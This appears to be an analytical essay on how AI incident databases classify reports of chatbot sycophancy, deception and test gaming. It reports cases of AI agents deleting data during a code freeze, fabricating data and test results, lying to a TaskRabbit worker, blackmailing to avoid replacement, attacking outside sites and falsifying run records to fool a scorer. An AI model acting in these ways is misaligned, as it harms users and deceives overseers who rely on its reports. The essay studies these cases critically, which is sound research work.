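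OpenAI has published some figures of this kind. According to Atherton, it estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent, and that recent updates had made responses that broke its standards 65 to 80% less common across several mental health domains. Incident entries can't supply rates like these, but the figures don't measure flattery, and OpenAI decided what counted as a bad response. Atherton also objects that the figures risk presenting harm as a rare error when it can arise from systems built to simulate care and keep people engaged.

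The argument from scope is weaker for events already in the database. Editors have accepted incident 1204, for example, and a label for alleged sycophancy would not add trivial cases to the collection. The label would let readers separate the entries in 5.1 where a chatbot reportedly affirmed a false belief from those where someone simply trusted a wrong answer.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards that includes a broader entry on sycophancy as a general behaviour. That entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots' Sycophancy Fuels Harmful Delusions and Mental Health Risks* (2026), draws on studies from MIT and Stanford and is not about a single victim, though its AI-generated summary still mentions suicides. According to the monitor's explanation for one news report in OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis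 in Canadian Man* (2025), ChatGPT "did not malfunction per se", but its design and training led to sycophantic behaviour.

The codes on the AIID's entries lack that distinction. The monitor records it in a sentence of explanation, so counting such cases would still mean searching text. Its entries can also be too broad to count. OECD's *AI Chatbots Reinforce Harmful Behaviors and Ignore Commands* (2026) combines studies of chatbots that validate users too readily with reports of AI agents that ignore commands and delete files. A researcher would have to split that entry before adding it to a total for either fault.

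## Deception: the codes given to entries on models said to have lied

Incident 1152 resembles the billing case. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent, which builds software from users' descriptions, deleted the live database a customer's business relied on. The customer, Jason Lemkin, whose company SaaStr runs an online community for software entrepreneurs, also accused the agent of inventing data and test results.

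Three of the five press reports in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* have headlines that accuse the agent of lying, and the Cybernews headline adds that it lied "to cover its tracks". The entry's only codes, which a machine assigned from the MIT taxonomy, are subdomain 7.3 (lack of capability or robustness), "AI", "post-deployment" and "unintentional". A program that wiped a database because of a simple bug could get the same codes.

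### What the agent did, and in what order

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) follows Lemkin's posts day by day. On 12 July he was pleased to have built a prototype in a few hours. On 17 July, his seventh day, he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood, although it had already cost him more than $600 on top of his subscription. The next day he complained that it "was lying and being deceptive all day". He said it had covered up bugs with fake data and reports, and lied about an automatic test of the code.

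Lemkin discovered the deletion on day 9, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025). The agent had wiped records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies during a code freeze, when he had forbidden any change without his permission. It also told him that Replit's rollback function, which restores an earlier version, couldn't recover the database, but he later found that it could.

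If the agent's fake data covered up anything, it was probably the earlier bugs, because Lemkin had complained about fake data the day before he found the deletion. When he asked the agent whether it had deleted the database, it said yes. The phrase "cover its tracks" suggests instead that the agent deleted the data and then invented more to hide the loss. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) states as fact that the agent fabricated data "to cover up the error". Some of the fake data may have come after the deletion, because the reports give no date for the 4,000 fictional people that Lemkin says the agent invented.

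### Lies, or answers made up without checking

Lemkin complained about several false outputs, which may have different explanations. The claim about rollback looks most like an ordinary error. It delayed the recovery, but it also made the damage seem permanent, which would be odd if the system were trying to hide what it had done. Language models that lack an answer often produce a plausible one. This is called confabulation, and it would be enough to explain the claim.

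The fictional people are harder to judge. Programmers often fill an unfinished app with sample data, and an agent trained on their code might do the same by default. That explanation would be weaker if Lemkin had told the agent not to make up data. He says he warned it eleven times in capital letters, but the reports differ on what he forbade. In The Economic Times' *AI goes rogue* (2025), the warnings are about changes to the code, while The Register quotes them just after mentioning the fictional records.

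The false test results are the best candidate for strategic deception, because they could make broken work look finished. The agent deceived Lemkin if it ran the test, registered the failure and reported a pass so that he would let it continue, but it confabulated if it never ran the test and wrote the kind of sentence that usually follows one.

Replit's logs could probably show whether the test ran. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced a full postmortem, but the entry's five reports don't include it. The press coverage relies heavily on Lemkin's own posts, so the five reports are not independent of one another.

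### Why the agent's confession is weak evidence

Lemkin said in a video that the agent "finally admitted it lied on purpose", and Tom's Hardware quotes other admissions, including that it "panicked instead of thinking". The agent made these admissions when questioned by an angry customer who had already told it what it had done. Lemkin's question about the database, for example, stated that the agent had acted without permission during a freeze. As with ChatGPT's reply to Jacob Irwin's mother, the agent may simply have been agreeing. The missing data confirmed the deletion but not the agent's motive, for which there was no comparable evidence.

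When asked, the agent also rated the severity of its behaviour at 95 out of 100 and wrote an apology that Lemkin said contained lies or half-truths. If he was right about the apology, there is little reason to trust the confession either.

The news site Common Dreams describes a similar case from February 2026, in which a user accused an agent called CofounderGPT of lying about a bug in a dashboard and faking a dataset to make the bug look fixed. The agent replied that it hadn't thought of this as lying and had been rushing "so you'd stop being angry". Taken literally, the reply gives a sycophantic motive for a deceptive act. But a sycophantic model might also have written it to soothe an angry user, whatever the real cause.

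### The same codes without the fabrication

The cause of Incident 1178, which the AIID's editors link to 1152 as similar, is much better documented. According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding assistant, to move the contents of a folder into a new sub-folder. The command to create the sub-folder failed, and Gemini did not detect the failure. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist renames the file instead. Gemini gave every file the same new name, so each one overwrote the last and only one survived.

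Gemini's output also included a confession, to "gross incompetence". Here the confession is hardly needed as evidence, because Gupta analysed the commands and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* links to a purported log of the whole session. Gemini never checked that the folder existed, which is an ordinary error that subdomain 7.3 fits well.

The Japanese version of the page, the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1178*, had machine-assigned codes in November 2026 that match those of Incident 1152 in every field. The fake data and false test results that Lemkin reported therefore made no visible difference to the codes.

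They may still have affected the machine's choice of code. The main harm in both cases was lost data, which may have determined the code, as dependence on a chatbot seems to have done in the entries on flattery. The comparison has another weakness, because WinBuzzer's article on Gemini also mentions that the Replit agent lied about its tests. The machine's input therefore included an allegation of lying both times, though in 1178 it was about a different system.

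A better comparison would use several cases that differ mainly in whether the agent fabricated something. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists at least eight more incidents in which a coding agent or similar tool reportedly deleted or reset someone's data. It also lists incident 1673, in which a Gemini 3.5 agent reportedly caused an outage and fabricated recovery records. If incidents like 1673 had different codes from the plain deletions, that would be some evidence that fabrication can affect the coding.

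An English copy of the page for 1178 from June 2026 had no codes, so the machine probably coded it later that year.

The link between the two incidents helps someone studying data loss but not someone studying fabrication, because only one of the incidents involves fabrication. The site also suggests similar incidents automatically by comparing text, and its first suggestion for both entries is a 2015 case about mislabelled photographs.

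### Whether 7.3 is the right code for the Replit case

Good reasons support the machine's choice. Lemkin complained that nothing in Replit could enforce a code freeze, so the ban was only an instruction that the agent might fail to follow. Masad responded with automatic separation of development and production databases, work on a planning mode in which the agent can't change the code, and better backups. These remedies address a lack of safeguards, which is a robustness problem. "Unintentional" is also right for the loss, even if the agent lied about the tests, because there is no sign that anyone wanted the database deleted.

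But none of those remedies would stop an agent from inventing a test result. A customer whose live database is safe could still release broken code because the agent said it had passed its tests. Someone who used the codes to decide what needs fixing would learn about the deletion but miss the false reports.

Replacing 7.3 with 7.1 (AI pursuing its own goals) would commit the database to a claim about the agent's goals, with little to support it besides Lemkin's accusation and a confession he had extracted. The entry's description mentions the reported fake data and test results and the incorrect claim about rollback, but doesn't call any of them a lie. A researcher can therefore find the fabrication by searching the text but not by filtering on the codes.

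The headlines don't seem to have swayed the machine, which could have taken "lies" at face value but chose the more cautious code.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

Incident 498, from March 2023, has much better evidence of motive. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside group that tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, described how an early version of the model tried to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The model contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, and the worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot.

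ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud. According to Boing Boing's *GPT-4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023), the model wrote, "I should not reveal that I am a robot," and added that it should make up an excuse. A *Telegraph* article in the AI Incident Database reports that the model then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

This meets both conditions for strategic deception, because GPT-4 had registered the truth and used the worker's false belief to get the puzzle solved. Written reasoning can be a poor guide to what produced a model's answer, but GPT-4 wrote its plan before the lie, and its next action matched the plan. Replit's agent, by contrast, explained itself only afterwards, when someone demanded an explanation.

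In April 2025, the AI Incident Database page for Incident 498 had three suitable codes: 7.1, "AI" and "intentional". The fourth, "post-deployment", was wrong because ARC had tested a prototype. By August 2026, the page had machine-assigned codes. The timing was now correctly given as "pre-deployment", but the incident had been moved from 7.1 to 4.3, which covers fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

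That code suits the incident only if a person did the deceiving. In the published account the excuse comes from the model, and nothing suggests that the researchers wanted to cheat anyone. One could still say that they deceived the worker through GPT-4, since they set up the test and the entry names them among the deployers. But it seems more likely that the machine that assigned the code matched a story about a tricked worker to a definition full of words for trickery. One of the entry's two reports, an excerpt from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), is about models that might make long-term plans and gather power, which points towards 7.1.

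The older copy doesn't show who assigned its codes. A person may have chosen 7.1 and a machine later replaced that code, or two versions of the same tool may have assigned different codes. Incident 498 is a documented example of the recoding that could explain why domain 7 shrank outside 7.3 between November 2025 and July 2026, though it may have moved before then.

Filtering on "AI", "intentional" and 7.1 would therefore have found incident 498 in April 2025, but it no longer does.

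Incident 498 also took place while CSET's annotators were at work, but they did not code it, and neither did anyone using GMF.

### Claude Opus 4's blackmail, a report without an incident

In May 2025 Anthropic published the results of a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company. The model learned from emails that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the change was having an affair. The testers also prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

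The AIID has a news article about this, HuffPost's *Amazon-Backed AI Model Would Try To Blackmail Engineers* (2025), as report 5267. In March 2026 the report's page listed no incident, whereas the pages for the articles on Replit and Gemini list theirs. Codes attach to incidents, so the article had none. The page gives no reason for the missing incident, but the editors' presumption against results that stay inside testing would explain it, since the company was fictional and no real engineer received a threat.

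Blackmail also isn't deception in itself. The model threatened to reveal something that was true within the scenario, and the threat worked only if the engineer understood the situation correctly. An entry on the test would be a poor example of a lie but a strong candidate for 7.1, because the model was trying to avoid replacement against its operators' wishes.

The same safety report included a finding about lying. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, reports that Apollo Research, an outside safety group, tested an early version of the model, found more strategic deception than in any other leading model it had studied, and advised Anthropic not to deploy that version. This finding received less attention than the blackmail, but it is more relevant to whether models deceive.

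In the blackmail scenario, the model could only accept replacement or blackmail the engineer. Anthropic noted that the model strongly preferred ethical means when it had any. The test therefore shows that the model could resort to blackmail when its options were this limited, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. In Anthropic's follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment*, models from every developer tested resorted to blackmail, leaks or similar acts in at least some cases, although their assigned business goals were harmless. Claude also misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was being tested. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

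The OECD's monitor, which also covers hazards, has an entry on the blackmail. *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025) combines the blackmail with reports that OpenAI's o3 bypassed shutdown commands. Its explanation refers to the models' "use and malfunction", though "malfunction" is a questionable word for a system that weighed two options and chose one.

### The codes side by side

| Entry and date of page copy | What the reports allege | MIT subdomain | Entity | Timing | Intent |
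|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 498, April 2025 | GPT-4 told a worker it had a vision impairment so that he or she would solve a CAPTCHA | 7.1 | AI | Post-deployment | Intentional |
| 498, August 2026 | The same | 4.3, by machine | AI | Pre-deployment | Intentional |
| 1152, 2026 | Replit's agent deleted a database, invented data and test results, and wrongly ruled out recovery | 7.3, by machine | AI | Post-deployment | Unintentional |
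| 1178, November 2026 | Gemini CLI overwrote files after misreading a failed command; no alleged deception | 7.3, by machine | AI | Post-deployment | Unintentional |
| 1633, September 2026 | Agents in a UK government test tried to trick real developers into accepting malicious code | None | None | None | None |
| Report 5267, March 2026 | Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer | No incident to code | None | None | None |

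Incident 498 is the only entry here coded "intentional" and the only one ever coded 7.1. Its victim also lost the least, since the worker only did a small job for a client who turned out to be a program. The researchers had a record of the model's reasoning because they were running a test. Lemkin suffered a real loss, but he had only the agent's messages and its later explanations.

Incident 1633 had no codes from any taxonomy in September 2026. Its description alleges attempts to deceive real people, so it could be a good test of whether the machine still assigns code 7.1 when a model tricks someone or now treats such cases as fraud.

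### People who deceive with AI

Most deception in the AI Incident Database is by humans. In incident 1479, which appears on the database's *St. Petersburg Police Department* page, a woman in Florida used a ChatGPT-generated image of a man who didn't exist in false reports of burglary and sexual battery. Subdomain 4.3 fits this case well.

Incident 1751 sounds similar to the Florida case because police received false information about a crime in both. According to its title, an Anthropic AI agent reportedly submitted a fabricated homicide tip to police in Philadelphia. The remedies differ, however. In the Florida case, the remedy is action against a person who misled the police, and perhaps limits on what image tools will produce. If no one told the Philadelphia agent to send the tip, the remedy is to change the agent or what it can do without approval. That incident would still need a closer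 look before anyone called it deception, because an agent could invent a tip the way others invent test results.

The Entity field should separate the two cases, with "Human" for Florida and "AI" for Philadelphia, but a coder could enter "AI" for the Florida image too, as they could for a voice that a scammer cloned with software. "Intentional" would fit the woman's purpose, and the three codes would then match those for GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker.

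Someone searching 4.3 for models that lied on their own initiative would mostly find incidents about people committing fraud. Incident 498 is easier to find because its timing code is "pre-deployment", while nearly all coded incidents are "post-deployment". Adding "pre-deployment" to the search would therefore leave a short list. But that search would find only lies told in tests before release, and would miss any agent that deceives someone once it is on sale.

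## Test gaming: the codes given to entries on models that cheated in evaluations

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking exercises. To pass an exercise, an agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. Some exercises were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and many of the agents given them looked for ways to cheat. Within days, hundreds of agents were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

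*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a detailed outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, far better evidence than most AIID entries have.

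### Cheating that stays inside the test

The attack is incident 1604 in the AIID. The cheating that came before it would probably not have had its own entry. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but on 8 July one of them set up a message board on a shared system. Within hours, agents using the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise without breaking into anything.

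If OpenAI had noticed this on 10 July and stopped the run, it might have discarded the scores and described the episode in the report it publishes with a new model. The AIID's editors would have had a specific event and identifiable systems, but no harm to anyone outside OpenAI, and by default they exclude failures that stay within testing. With hindsight, the episode could be called near harm, since stopping the run would have prevented the attack, but nobody on 10 July would have known that an attack had been prevented.

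A CSETv1 annotator would have recorded a developer's test in controlled conditions and no harm, exactly as for an honest run.

Developers probably catch much test gaming in their own tests, where it harms no outsiders and the only public record is a passage in a model report. The number of AIID entries on gamed tests therefore can't be used to estimate how often models cheat.

Incident 1613 shows that editors can create an entry even when a test has little effect outside its environment. According to the AI Incident Database's *Anthropic* page, Anthropic told an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview to get out of a restricted test environment and contact a researcher. The model did so, then posted information about how it had got out on several public websites, which was not part of the exercise. Without those posts, this would have been a test in which the model followed its instructions.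 An annotator could still code the incident as a developer's test in controlled conditions, although the posts appeared outside those conditions.

The AI Incident Database's editors don't seem to require proof of damage once an AI system has reached outsiders. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran one hacking challenge 122 times and found that some agents had directed "potentially harmful activity" at real people and organisations. This became incident 1633, although the database reports that no real-world harm was identified. In incident 1700, Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test and stopped each time after recognising that the target was real. The database records Google's claim that no harm resulted. Both incidents may have been included as near harm, though Gemini stopped itself, which is usually not enough to qualify under the editors' guide.

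METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes transcripts from METR's own evaluations and two incidents that companies shared anonymously, so a case can qualify without a news report. But it leaves out evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour, which the AIID accepts if outsiders are affected. Unlike the AIID's taxonomies, it also grades each incident for overreach and deception, in four tiers based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the behaviour.

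### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The agents could already produce correct flags, so they had no obvious need to steal any, but they believed the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. Many therefore worked on fooling the scorer. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the scorer worked. They also understand that OpenAI had no such check in place, in which case the agents could have cheated successfully without the attack.

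OpenAI described the motive slightly differently when it first disclosed the attack, saying that the models inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to the exercises and looked for secret information they could use to cheat. The description in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* also mentions access to test solutions, which suggests the models were trying to steal the answers.

Both versions are test gaming, but they call for different precautions. Better protection for the answers would help against theft, but it would do less about agents that already have the answers and try to find out how an examiner will check them. Removing the impossible exercises would help in both cases.

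The investigators' version seems more likely because it explains why agents with working flags kept going. But the transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and the data missed a small part of the activity. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say that, except where noted, this left out nothing important to their conclusions.

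In November 2026, Incident 1604 had 12 reports, including two from OpenAI and one from Hugging Face, but not the investigators' report. Someone coding the attack from those 12 reports would need another source to learn about the scorer, and so might never learn about it.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own runs. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. The agents were trying to mislead an automated scorer, but these transcripts would also have misled any staff who relied on them. An accurate record of the incident would therefore include both test gaming and attempted strategic deception. Subdomain 7.1 of the MIT taxonomy would fit the incident well, but that code alone can't show that both were involved.

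The OECD's monitor also has an entry on the attack, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), which attributes it to an AI system's "malfunction and unauthorized use". "Malfunction" could describe a crash, and "unauthorized use" suggests that a person used the system without permission. A reader couldn't learn from either term that the agents were trying to pass a test.

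### Break-ins that gamed no score

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found that three of its models had compromised real organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

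The AIID has a separate entry for each model:

- In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1627* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company whose web domain matched that of a fictional target, and accessed a database. In four runs it continued after recognising that the target was probably real.
- In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package while pursuing a fictional target. The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from a security company to get further into its infrastructure.
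- In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1629* (2026), an internal research model compromised a real company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

The damage resembles that in the Hugging Face case, but Anthropic says these models worked only on the assigned task in each case and falsely believed that everything they could reach was part of the test. They went beyond what their testers wanted, but they weren't trying to score without doing the work. In the billing case, the equivalent would be an assistant that carefully repairs the wrong shop's code because the two shops have similar names.

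The false belief explains incident 1629 well, since the model stopped once it learned the truth. It explains the four runs in incident 1627 less convincingly. Anthropic acknowledges that an older model sometimes continued after getting evidence that it was on the open internet, and a mistake about the target can't fully explain what it did after that. The model may have put the task ahead of the company's interests or failed to draw the obvious conclusion from what it had noticed, but neither would be test gaming.

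Other developers have had similar accidents. The AI Incident Database also describes a Meta model that gained internet access through a faulty test set-up and exploited a weakness in an outside service. A count of evaluations that reached real systems would greatly overstate the number of models that cheated, because it would include these accidents as well as the attack on Hugging Face.

### The impossible task and Epoch AI's website

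The AIID dates incident 1828 to 20 October 2026. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* confirms the month and reports three events, all involving the testing firm Trajectory Labs.

Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, Trajectory Labs told agents to retrieve the official answers to FrontierMath problems that didn't exist, and kept telling them not to give up. The firm wanted to see whether agents would take unauthorised actions when a task was impossible. It identified the agents as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI has not independently verified this.

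On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live site. Epoch AI noticed and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. Epoch AI received 487 messages in three hours, some from agents posing as its employees. Trajectory Labs moved the test to a copy of the site, but on 23 October some agents recognised the copy and got back to the real one. From 26 October, Epoch AI agreed to further tests, knowing the agents would have internet access. Epoch AI said the agents accessed no private data in any of the three events.

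The agents were asked only to retrieve the answers, not to solve any mathematics, and they tried to do so by unauthorised means. This makes the case closer to the Anthropic break-ins than to the attack on Hugging Face, although here the testers deliberately set an impossible task. The description on the AI Incident Database's *AI evaluation organizations* page mentions an "impossible benchmark task", which a reader could easily take to mean that the agents cheated on a mathematics test.

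The false identities fit strategic deception better, because an agent that posed as an employee was trying to create a false belief that would help it get the answers. Epoch AI's staff were probably not fooled, since they had set up the channel for the agents, so a strict coder would call this attempted deception.

Incident 1828 would also be difficult to code for intent. The testers hoped to learn whether agents would misbehave, so some misbehaviour was foreseeable. But they had not told the agents to break in or pose as staff, and Epoch AI had agreed only to the last round of tests. A single value for the whole incident can't show that the right code for intent changed between 20 and 26 October.

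Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) summarises a Reuters report on thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that traded answers to a timed test on an abandoned German wiki. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* attributes thousands of edits to them. If the agents were supposed to work alone, sharing answers was test gaming, regardless of any harm to the wiki. Because the wiki was little used, a scheme based on harm would rank this incident far below the Anthropic break-ins, even though no score was gamed in those.

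### Entries that nobody has coded

| Entry and date of page copy | What the reports allege | Was a score gamed? | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1604, 24 November 2026 | OpenAI agents under test attacked Hugging Face | Attempted | None |
| 1627, 23 November 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company during a test | No | None |
| 1628, 22 November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 published a package that compromised a real company | No | None |
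| 1629, 24 November 2026 | An Anthropic research model broke into a real company, then stopped | No | None |
| 65, 2026 | An agent in a video game collected points instead of finishing a race | Yes, a training score | CSETv0: Specification. MIT, by machine: 7.1, AI, post-deployment, unintentional |

The four entries from 2026 have no codes from any taxonomy, so they can't show whether coders distinguish test gaming from acting outside the permitted scope, and they aren't evidence that a category is missing. Only the automated system that applies the MIT taxonomy still seems to be adding codes, and in the second half of 2026 it was coding older entries. The list that describes incident 1828 doesn't give the incident's codes.

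If the machine classifies these entries, several codes would be defensible. The attack on Hugging Face fits 7.1, but the intrusion could also place it under privacy and security. The machine might even code it under malicious actors because the reports describe a cyberattack, as it did with GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker. The three Anthropic incidents could receive the same security codes, but subdomain 7.3 (lack of capability or robustness) suits them better, at least where the model mistook a real company for a fictional one.

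Mylius's tool would have trouble distinguishing the three Anthropic incidents, because it chooses codes from the reports and all three entries have the same 16. It would read the same text for the model that stopped and the model that carried on, although the editors' descriptions do distinguish the incidents. The tool also uses Anthropic's Claude, so a Claude model might judge the intentions of other Claude models. There is no sign that this would bias the codes, but it would be a good reason for a person to check them.

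The wording of the reports could also make gaming and overreach harder to tell apart. One of OpenAI's reports on the Hugging Face attack has "misaligned models" in its title, and Anthropic's later report on its own incidents is called an "alignment assessment". A machine that associates such language with 7.1 might give that code to all four entries. Subdomain 7.1 had at most eight incidents in July 2026, while the AIID has at least ten entries from 2026 about AI systems that reached outsiders during evaluations. Coding them all as 7.1 would more than double the subdomain, and in most of the added cases no model had gamed a score.

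### A boat that went round in circles

The much older *Incident 65* dates from 2016, when OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, using the game's points as the reward. The agent went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. This is reward hacking, but the agent exploited a training score rather than an evaluation. The entry lists OpenAI as both the developer and the harmed party, and no outsider was affected. Editors would probably reject it under the current presumption against results that stay inside testing.

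CSET's early annotators coded the problem as "Specification", meaning that the system's behaviour didn't match what its designer intended. So at least one of the 45 incidents with that value is reward hacking. The automated classification under the MIT taxonomy was 7.1, which is also correct and shows that the code is in use. This may have been easier to get right because the only report is OpenAI's own post, "Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild", which explains the failure in almost the same terms as the definition of 7.1. News reports on a hacking attack are unlikely to match the definition so closely.

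The other MIT codes are less useful. "Post-deployment" is an odd description of a research experiment, and a researcher who looked for misbehaviour in tests by filtering on "pre-deployment" would miss the incident. "Unintentional" is correct in the sense that OpenAI did not want the boat to circle. But a researcher looking for systems that pursued goals of their own would also miss the incident if they searched for 7.1 together with "intentional".

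The entry lists CSETv1 and GMF as applied taxonomies, but they add almost nothing. The only visible CSETv1 codes are a date and a "no" for one kind of intangible harm. The four questions about tests, which suit this incident unusually well, have no visible answers, and no GMF labels appear. An entry may therefore name a taxonomy even if its coders recorded nothing about the failure, so a count of coded incidents based on those names could be too high.

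The old CSETv0 field for the type of problem would code the 2026 cases better than anything CSET has used since. Going by incident 65, an annotator could code the attack on Hugging Face as "Specification", because OpenAI wanted agents that could do the exercises, but they tried to fool the scorer instead. "Assurance" would also fit, since OpenAI did not detect the breach for days, according to the OECD. The three Anthropic incidents could go under "Robustness", which covers unsafe operation caused by the system's environment, in this case an internet connection that should not have been there. The four runs in which Opus 4.7 continued against a target it had recognised as probably real would still be hard to code.

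## Whether incident codes should record deception and gaming

Some of the AIID's 2026 entries describe agents that posed as a company's staff or falsified records of their own runs. None of the applied taxonomies has a field for either act. Separate codes for strategic deception and test gaming would make such entries easy to find, but coders would have to judge from public reports what a system was trying to do.

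### The case for separate codes

One reason to separate the behaviours is that they have different causes. In the billing case, the wrong folder came from a fault in the software around the assistant, while the flattery may come from training on approval ratings. An assistant can game a test only if it can satisfy the measure without doing the work, and it lies only if it has a goal that the programmer's false belief would serve.

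But these causes can overlap. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. On hard tasks, agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the work or appear to complete it. Training that rewards the appearance of finished work could teach an agent both to rewrite a test and to lie about it. Differences in cause are therefore a better reason to separate ordinary error from the rest than to separate gaming from deception.

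Different causes also need different remedies. For example, tests that the assistant can't edit would prevent the rewriting but not the lie told to meet the midnight deadline.

The shop needs to know much less. If it ran its forty original tests from a protected copy before installing anything, it would find the six failures in all four versions of the case. This check would miss the problem only if the assistant had written code to fit the tests' sample invoices. So the argument from remedies is strong for developers, who have to change the model, but weaker for customers, who can check its work without knowing why it was wrong.

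According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of incidents attributed to lack of capability or robustness (subdomain 7.3, where the machine put the Replit case) has fallen every year since 2021. That decline doesn't show that false reports by coding agents are becoming rarer. Suppose 30 of one year's 100 incidents are in 7.3, and one of those involves a lying agent. The next year, 40 of 200 incidents are in 7.3, and eight of those involve lying agents. The share in 7.3 falls from 30% to 20%, even though incidents involving lying agents rise eightfold.

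A separate code would show that rise, but not whether it came from agents becoming more deceptive, more people using them or journalists taking more interest. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) tried to measure such a trend outside the AIID. Mylius also built the tool behind the MIT codes. The paper defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the system's developers or deployers intend.

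The team collected about 3.4 million posts on X that mentioned AI alongside words suggesting scheming or alarm and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discarded nearly 95% of the posts, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the remaining 183,420 on a nine-point scale. A score of five meant that the post showed clear evidence of apparently misaligned or covert behaviour, and that an ordinary explanation was less plausible. After merging duplicates, the team had 698 incidents from the five months to 12 March 2026 that scored five or more.

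The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so more talk about scheming is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Wider use of coding agents might explain it, because the team did not adjust for that. Of the 698 incidents, 516 had the lowest qualifying score.

The total also doesn't measure deception, because it includes behaviour that was misaligned but not hidden. In the highest-scoring incident, a volunteer rejected an agent's code contribution to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and the agent then published a blog post shaming the volunteer. The post was hostile and apparently aimed at getting the contribution accepted, but the agent acted openly. Measuring a trend in lying would require a narrower incident code than "scheming".

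Shaffer Shane and colleagues also conclude that the AIID systematically under-represents scheming, partly because news reports favour novel, emotive or deadly events. Some of the gap is deliberate, since the AIID's editors require harm or near harm, while a post on X can describe scheming that involved neither.

### The case against

The most serious objection to recording deception and gaming is that public reports rarely show motive. But the AIID already depends on a judgement that nobody can verify directly. Paeth and colleagues point out that saying an AI system caused harm means saying what would have happened if it had behaved differently, which may be impossible to establish. They argue that this uncertainty should not deter incident reporting, just as it has not stopped people in aviation and cybersecurity from collecting reports.

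The comparison is imperfect because reports on a deleted database usually contain enough to judge whether the data would have survived without the agent, but seldom show whether the agent knew that a test had failed. Still, there was good evidence of motive for GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker and for the attack on Hugging Face. The objection is therefore a reason to expect many entries marked "not established", but not to leave out the field. That mark is better than a blank, which could also mean that nobody had coded the entry.

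Critics could also object that coders would copy the press's words. Two of the OECD monitor's AI-generated summaries illustrate the risk. The one on Replit says the agent fabricated data "to cover up the error". OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) says another agent "mistakenly" deleted a company's production database after misinterpreting a routine task. The wording may reflect a real difference between the incidents, because only the Replit summary mentions invented data. But both summaries state a cause as fact. Tom's Hardware was more careful about Replit, writing that the agent "apparently" tried to cover up what it had done and putting "lied" in quotation marks. A coder who read only the OECD's summary would not see that doubt.

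Instructions can counter this. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told their model to "default to mundane error" when in doubt and to choose the lower of two scores when undecided. The MIT tool also did not follow the headlines about Replit, at least in the code it assigned. But a rule that favours ordinary explanations will miss the most successful deceptions, because a lie that leaves little evidence looks like a mistake.

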